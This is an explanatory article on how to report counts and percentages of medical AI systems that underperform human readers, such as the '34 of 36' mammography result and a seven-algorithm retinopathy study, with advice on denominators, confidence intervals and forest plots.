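"94% of AI systems failed" misleads because the percentage comes first and the facts behind it come later or never. An author can avoid this by settling those facts in order, since the count depends on how failure is defined and the choice of interval depends on how many studies the systems came from.

### A procedure in five steps

1. Name the failure criterion. Readers need to know which human reader the researchers compared the system with, on which measure, and how they set the operating threshold. "Lower specificity than the first radiologist at the same sensitivity" does this in ten words. If only a shortfall beyond some margin counted, give the margin.
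2. Give the count with its denominator, and say what the denominator contains. Two versions of one product may be two systems, but they are only one product.
3. Say where the systems came from and when the researchers tested them. A competition entry isn't a product on sale, and someone reading years later needs the date. If companies declined to take part, say how many.
4. Show the count for each study, or for each dataset if several studies used the same images.
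5. Decide whether a percentage and an interval would tell readers anything more.

*Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane handbook for systematic reviews, is the closest thing to official advice on such counts. The chapter is about treatments, but its logic also applies to tests. McKenzie and Brennan accept a count of results by direction (better or worse) if each study or other independent unit contributes only one result. In their invented example, 10 of 12 trials favour midwife-led care, which they report as 83% with a 95% confidence interval of 55% to 95%. They reject counts based on statistical significance, because a study too small to detect a real benefit would be counted as showing no benefit.

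McKenzie and Brennan also warn that some reviewers call the studies they review too different to combine, then combine them anyway by writing "X of Y studies found". Freeman and colleagues did something similar. They described their studies one by one because the studies varied so much, but reported 34 of 36 systems in the abstract. If each independent unit contributed one result, the 36 systems would count as three results at most, and perhaps only two, because the two Swedish studies share many of the same women.

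### When to add a percentage and an interval

| Systems tested | Count | Percentage | 95% interval for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 20 | Yes, with each system's result | No | Usually none; Clopper–Pearson if the systems are independent and the author wants to generalise |
| Several dozen, independent | Yes | Yes, as a whole number | Wilson |
| Several dozen, clustered | Yes, for each study | Only beside the count | Korn–Graubard with nine or more studies; otherwise none |
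| Every product on a dated list | Yes | Yes, if there are 20 or more | None |

The cutoff of 20 comes from *Summarizing Data* and is arbitrary. Other experts give percentages for smaller samples, as in the example of 10 of 12 trials. The disagreement matters little as long as the percentage appears with its count and interval. But it is safer to leave the percentage out, because people copy percentages without that information, and with 12 systems each one changes the percentage by about eight points.

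If the 36 systems had been independent, with different developers and different test images, "34 of 36 (94%, 95% interval 82% to 98%)" would have been a good way to report the result. A large number of systems doesn't make them independent. *Comparison of 21 artificial intelligence algorithms in automated diabetic retinopathy screening* (Kubin, Huhtinen and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 algorithms on the same 156 patients, so all 21 results belong to one cluster.

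For clustered systems, the Korn–Graubard method adapts the Clopper–Pearson interval by using a smaller sample size. NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, a guide for users of American health survey data, gives the formula:

n* = (n ÷ design effect) × (t₁ ÷ t₂)²

Here t₁ and t₂ are the multipliers that replace 1.96 when an analyst has to estimate the variance from limited data. t₁ has n − 1 degrees of freedom. t₂ has degrees of freedom equal to the number of clusters minus the number of strata, which is two for three studies in a single stratum. For the 94%, the clustered standard error gives an effective sample size of about 14.3, t₁ is 2.03 and t₂ is 4.30. The adjusted sample size is therefore 3.2 systems, and the interval runs from 27% to 100%. Saying that three studies are too few to estimate a general failure rate would be more useful to readers than this interval. The table's minimum of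 nine studies follows from the agency's rule that a percentage with fewer than eight degrees of freedom needs a special review.

A complete census might cover every product approved for a given use in one country on a given date. A percentage from such a census doesn't need a confidence interval, but each product's sensitivity and specificity still do.

### Rewriting the 94%

A headline could read:

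> 34 of 36 AI systems, mostly contest entries, trail a radiologist at reading mammograms

This wording restores the denominator and shows that most of the systems weren't products. It leaves out the failure criterion and the date, so anyone who repeats it later should add "in tests published by 2021".

For the abstract:

> Of 36 AI systems tested on past mammograms, 34 were less accurate than the original radiologist: all 32 from a 2016–17 competition and two of three commercial products. The third commercial product and Google Health's system were not.

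Readers can now see that the studies disagreed and that nearly all the failures came from the competition. The sentence is 15 words longer than the published clause and still doesn't show how far the systems fell short. It also relies on the reconstructed breakdown, which the reviewers would have to confirm before printing it.

A table row can include the conditions. The second row covers the review's other result, that "all five" systems in small laboratory studies were more accurate than a single radiologist.

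| Comparison | Count | By study or role | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone less accurate than the original radiologist | 34 of 36 | DREAM 32 of 32; Salim 2 of 3; Google 0 of 1 | Past mammograms; thresholds mostly matched to the radiologist |
| Higher sensitivity with AI than for the average radiologist without it | 5 of 5 | AI alone 2 of 2; AI as an aid 3 of 3 | Laboratory reading; 48% of women had cancer |

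The rows are the most complete version, but they are hard to quote, and many readers never get as far as the tables.

### Rewriting "all five"

The laboratory result needs more rewriting than the 94% figure because its five systems performed two different tasks. The figures below come from Freeman and colleagues, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Product | Role of the AI | Women | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity |
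|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHealth | Alone | 285 | +14.2 | Set equal |
| Transpara 1.4.0 | Alone | 199 | +3 | Set equal |
| Transpara 1.3.0 | Aid | 240 | +3 | +2 |
| MammoScreen 1 | Aid | 240 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| cmAssist | Aid | 122 | +11 | −0.9 |

The last three studies compared radiologists using AI with the same radiologists working without it, so they can show that a product helps, but not that it is more accurate than a radiologist. The five systems are only four products, because Transpara appears twice. Therapixel, which makes MammoScreen, won the DREAM challenge, so it has one system among the 34 failures and another among the five successes.

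The headline could be "AI found more cancers, or helped radiologists find more, in five small laboratory tests". An abstract could say:

> Five laboratory studies evaluated four products and included 1,086 women, 48% of whom had cancer. In two studies, AI alone had higher sensitivity than the average radiologist, and in three, radiologists had higher sensitivity with AI than without it.

These versions drop the simple but unfair contrast between "all five" and "34 of 36". "Higher sensitivity" is narrower than "more accurate", but it is true of all five studies, whether or not cmAssist's gain in sensitivity outweighed its slight loss of specificity. The abstract needs to state how unusual the mix of patients was because the headline omits it.

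### Seven algorithms for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye, and it can cause blindness. *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms for detecting it on photographs taken at veterans' hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta between 2006 and 2018. Of the 23 companies invited, five took part. The results don't cover later versions of the algorithms, so the study is now a historical example.

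For the main comparison with human graders, specialists regraded the images from 735 visits. Lee and colleagues concluded that "three of seven (42.86%)" algorithms had sensitivity comparable to the graders' and "one of seven (14.29%)" had comparable specificity. Each algorithm accounts for about 14 percentage points, so the decimal places are meaningless.

The criterion for "comparable" is a bigger problem, because the count changes with it. The three algorithms with "comparable" sensitivity appear to be E, F and G, although E and F did significantly better than the graders. Algorithm A had significantly higher specificity than the graders, but the count of one leaves it out. If "comparable" means "not significantly worse", at least two of the seven qualified on specificity, and only G was not significantly worse on either measure. If an algorithm had to equal or exceed the graders' measured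 values on both, none qualified, because G was slightly lower on each.

In the same paper, Lee and colleagues warned that algorithm A would miss 25.58% of the most advanced cases, all of which the human graders had caught. That percentage fits a small count, 11 of 43 cases. The published P value of 0.000977 also fits 11 missed cases, because it equals 2 × 0.5¹¹, the result of a paired test when all 11 disagreements go against the algorithm. The Wilson interval for 11 of 43 is 15% to 40%. The warning holds even at the low end of that range, since missing 15% of such cases would be dangerous.

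The news item *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* (2021) handled the main result fairly well. Its headline gives the variation between algorithms instead of a failure rate, and its subheading says that only one "met the performance of human screeners". But "met" treats the lack of a significant difference as equality. A better sentence would be:

> None of the seven algorithms, which came from 5 of the 23 invited companies, matched the human graders on both sensitivity and specificity. The closest was 1.7 percentage points lower on sensitivity and 3.1 points lower on specificity.

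A larger English study, *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025), corrected some of these faults. It tested eight products on 202,886 screening visits, named them all and listed the 25 manufacturers invited to take part. Three of the companies had also taken part in the American study, so the seven systems in that study and the eight in this one can't be counted as 15 independent systems. Because the American results are anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether those three companies' products had improved.

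Rudnicka and colleagues gave ranges instead of a failure rate. Sensitivity for disease that needed referral ranged from 83.7% to 98.7%, and the products flagged between 4.3% and 61.4% of people with no visible retinopathy. Their summary states that "multiple algorithms" met the standards set in advance. In *Platform tests commercial algorithms for NHS use for bias*, pharmaphorum turned this into a report that all eight "passed the test". The standard for human graders required sensitivity above 85%, so at least one product fell short. Stating in the summary how many products met the standards would have made that mistake less likely.

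In the commentary *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies*, Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), several of whom co-wrote the English study, want such openness to become normal. They compare the anonymous American results to a trial that finds a cancer drug works but doesn't name it. They accept that insisting on names may affect which companies volunteer, so they want researchers to publish the full list of those invited.

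### A plot instead of a percentage

A forest plot can show what the percentage leaves out. Each system has its own row, with a dot for the difference between its result and the human reader's, and a horizontal line for the 95% interval. A vertical line marks zero difference. McKenzie and Brennan recommend the plot even when reviewers don't combine the studies. Reviewers then leave out the diamond that usually shows the average. For AI systems, the plot should group the rows by dataset and show sensitivity and specificity side by side.

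The interval has to be for the difference, which depends on the cases where the system and the human disagree. If the human alone is right in b cases and the system alone in c, out of n, the calculation is:

difference = (c − b)/n, with standard error √(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n

Lee and colleagues don't report these counts, but their percentages and P values fit 343 visits that needed referral and 390 that didn't. Among the 343, the graders were right and algorithm G was wrong in 24, and the reverse was true in 18. The difference, algorithm G minus graders, is −6/343, or −1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9. The other figures below were calculated the same way. "Lower" means that the paper's text shows only the direction of the difference.

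| Algorithm | Sensitivity compared with graders | Specificity compared with graders |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lower | +5.6 (+1.1 to +10.2) |
| E | +10.5 (+6.4 to +14.6) | Lower |
| F | +10.5 (+6.4 to +14.5) | Lower |
| G | −1.7 (−5.4 to +1.9) | −3.1 (−7.3 to +1.2) |

Algorithm G could be slightly better than the graders or more than five points worse on either measure, so it would fail a non-inferiority test with a five-point margin. Calling its performance "similar" was therefore too generous. Algorithms B, C and D were each significantly worse on at least one measure, but the text doesn't give enough detail to fill in their rows.

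The published intervals are also too narrow to copy into a plot. The paper gives G's sensitivity as 80.47%, with a 95% interval of 79.0% to 81.9%. That interval extends only one standard error either side of the estimate, and the standard error is calculated from all 735 visits instead of the 343 that count towards sensitivity. The 95% Wilson interval for 276 of 343 is 76% to 84%.

A plot of the 36 breast screening systems would have 32 rows for the DREAM challenge and four for the rest. Readers would see that most of the systems came from one competition, and they would see the size of each shortfall. The plot would fill most of a page, and the challenge's organisers would have to supply the results, because the review gives the gap from the Swedish radiologist for only two of the 32.

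### Practical objections

The most important fact fits within a word limit. "Thirty-four of 36 AI systems (32 from one competition) were less accurate than the original radiologist" takes up no more space than the published clause. The full breakdown can go in the results section.

Some editors insist on percentages, and journals usually ask for them alongside the counts. "34 of 36 (94%)" meets this requirement, and "1 of 7 (14%)" is harmless if the count comes first. An author with fewer than 20 systems can also cite *Summarizing Data* to support leaving the percentage out.

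In the experiments on numerical ranges, giving a range reduced trust only slightly, which may reassure authors who worry that a range will put readers off. Where a range would be awkward, authors can show the uncertainty by giving the counts by study instead. For example, "from 0 of 1 to 32 of 32" makes it obvious that the studies didn't agree.

An interval suggests random sampling, and the 36 systems were not a random sample, so the range of 82% to 98% doesn't belong in the abstract. If the range appears in the full text, the author should state that the uncertainty is at least that wide.

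### A checklist for readers

A reader who meets a bare percentage of AI systems can ask:

- Is it a percentage of systems, patients, answers or studies?
- How many were there in all? The paper's abstract often says. Without a denominator, "94%" means only "most of the systems in some test", and figures such as 14%, 29% and 43% may be sevenths.
- Whom did the systems do worse than, on which measure, and by how much?
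- How many separate studies, sets of images and developers did the systems come from?
- When did the researchers test them, and are those versions still in use?
- Which systems could have taken part but didn't?
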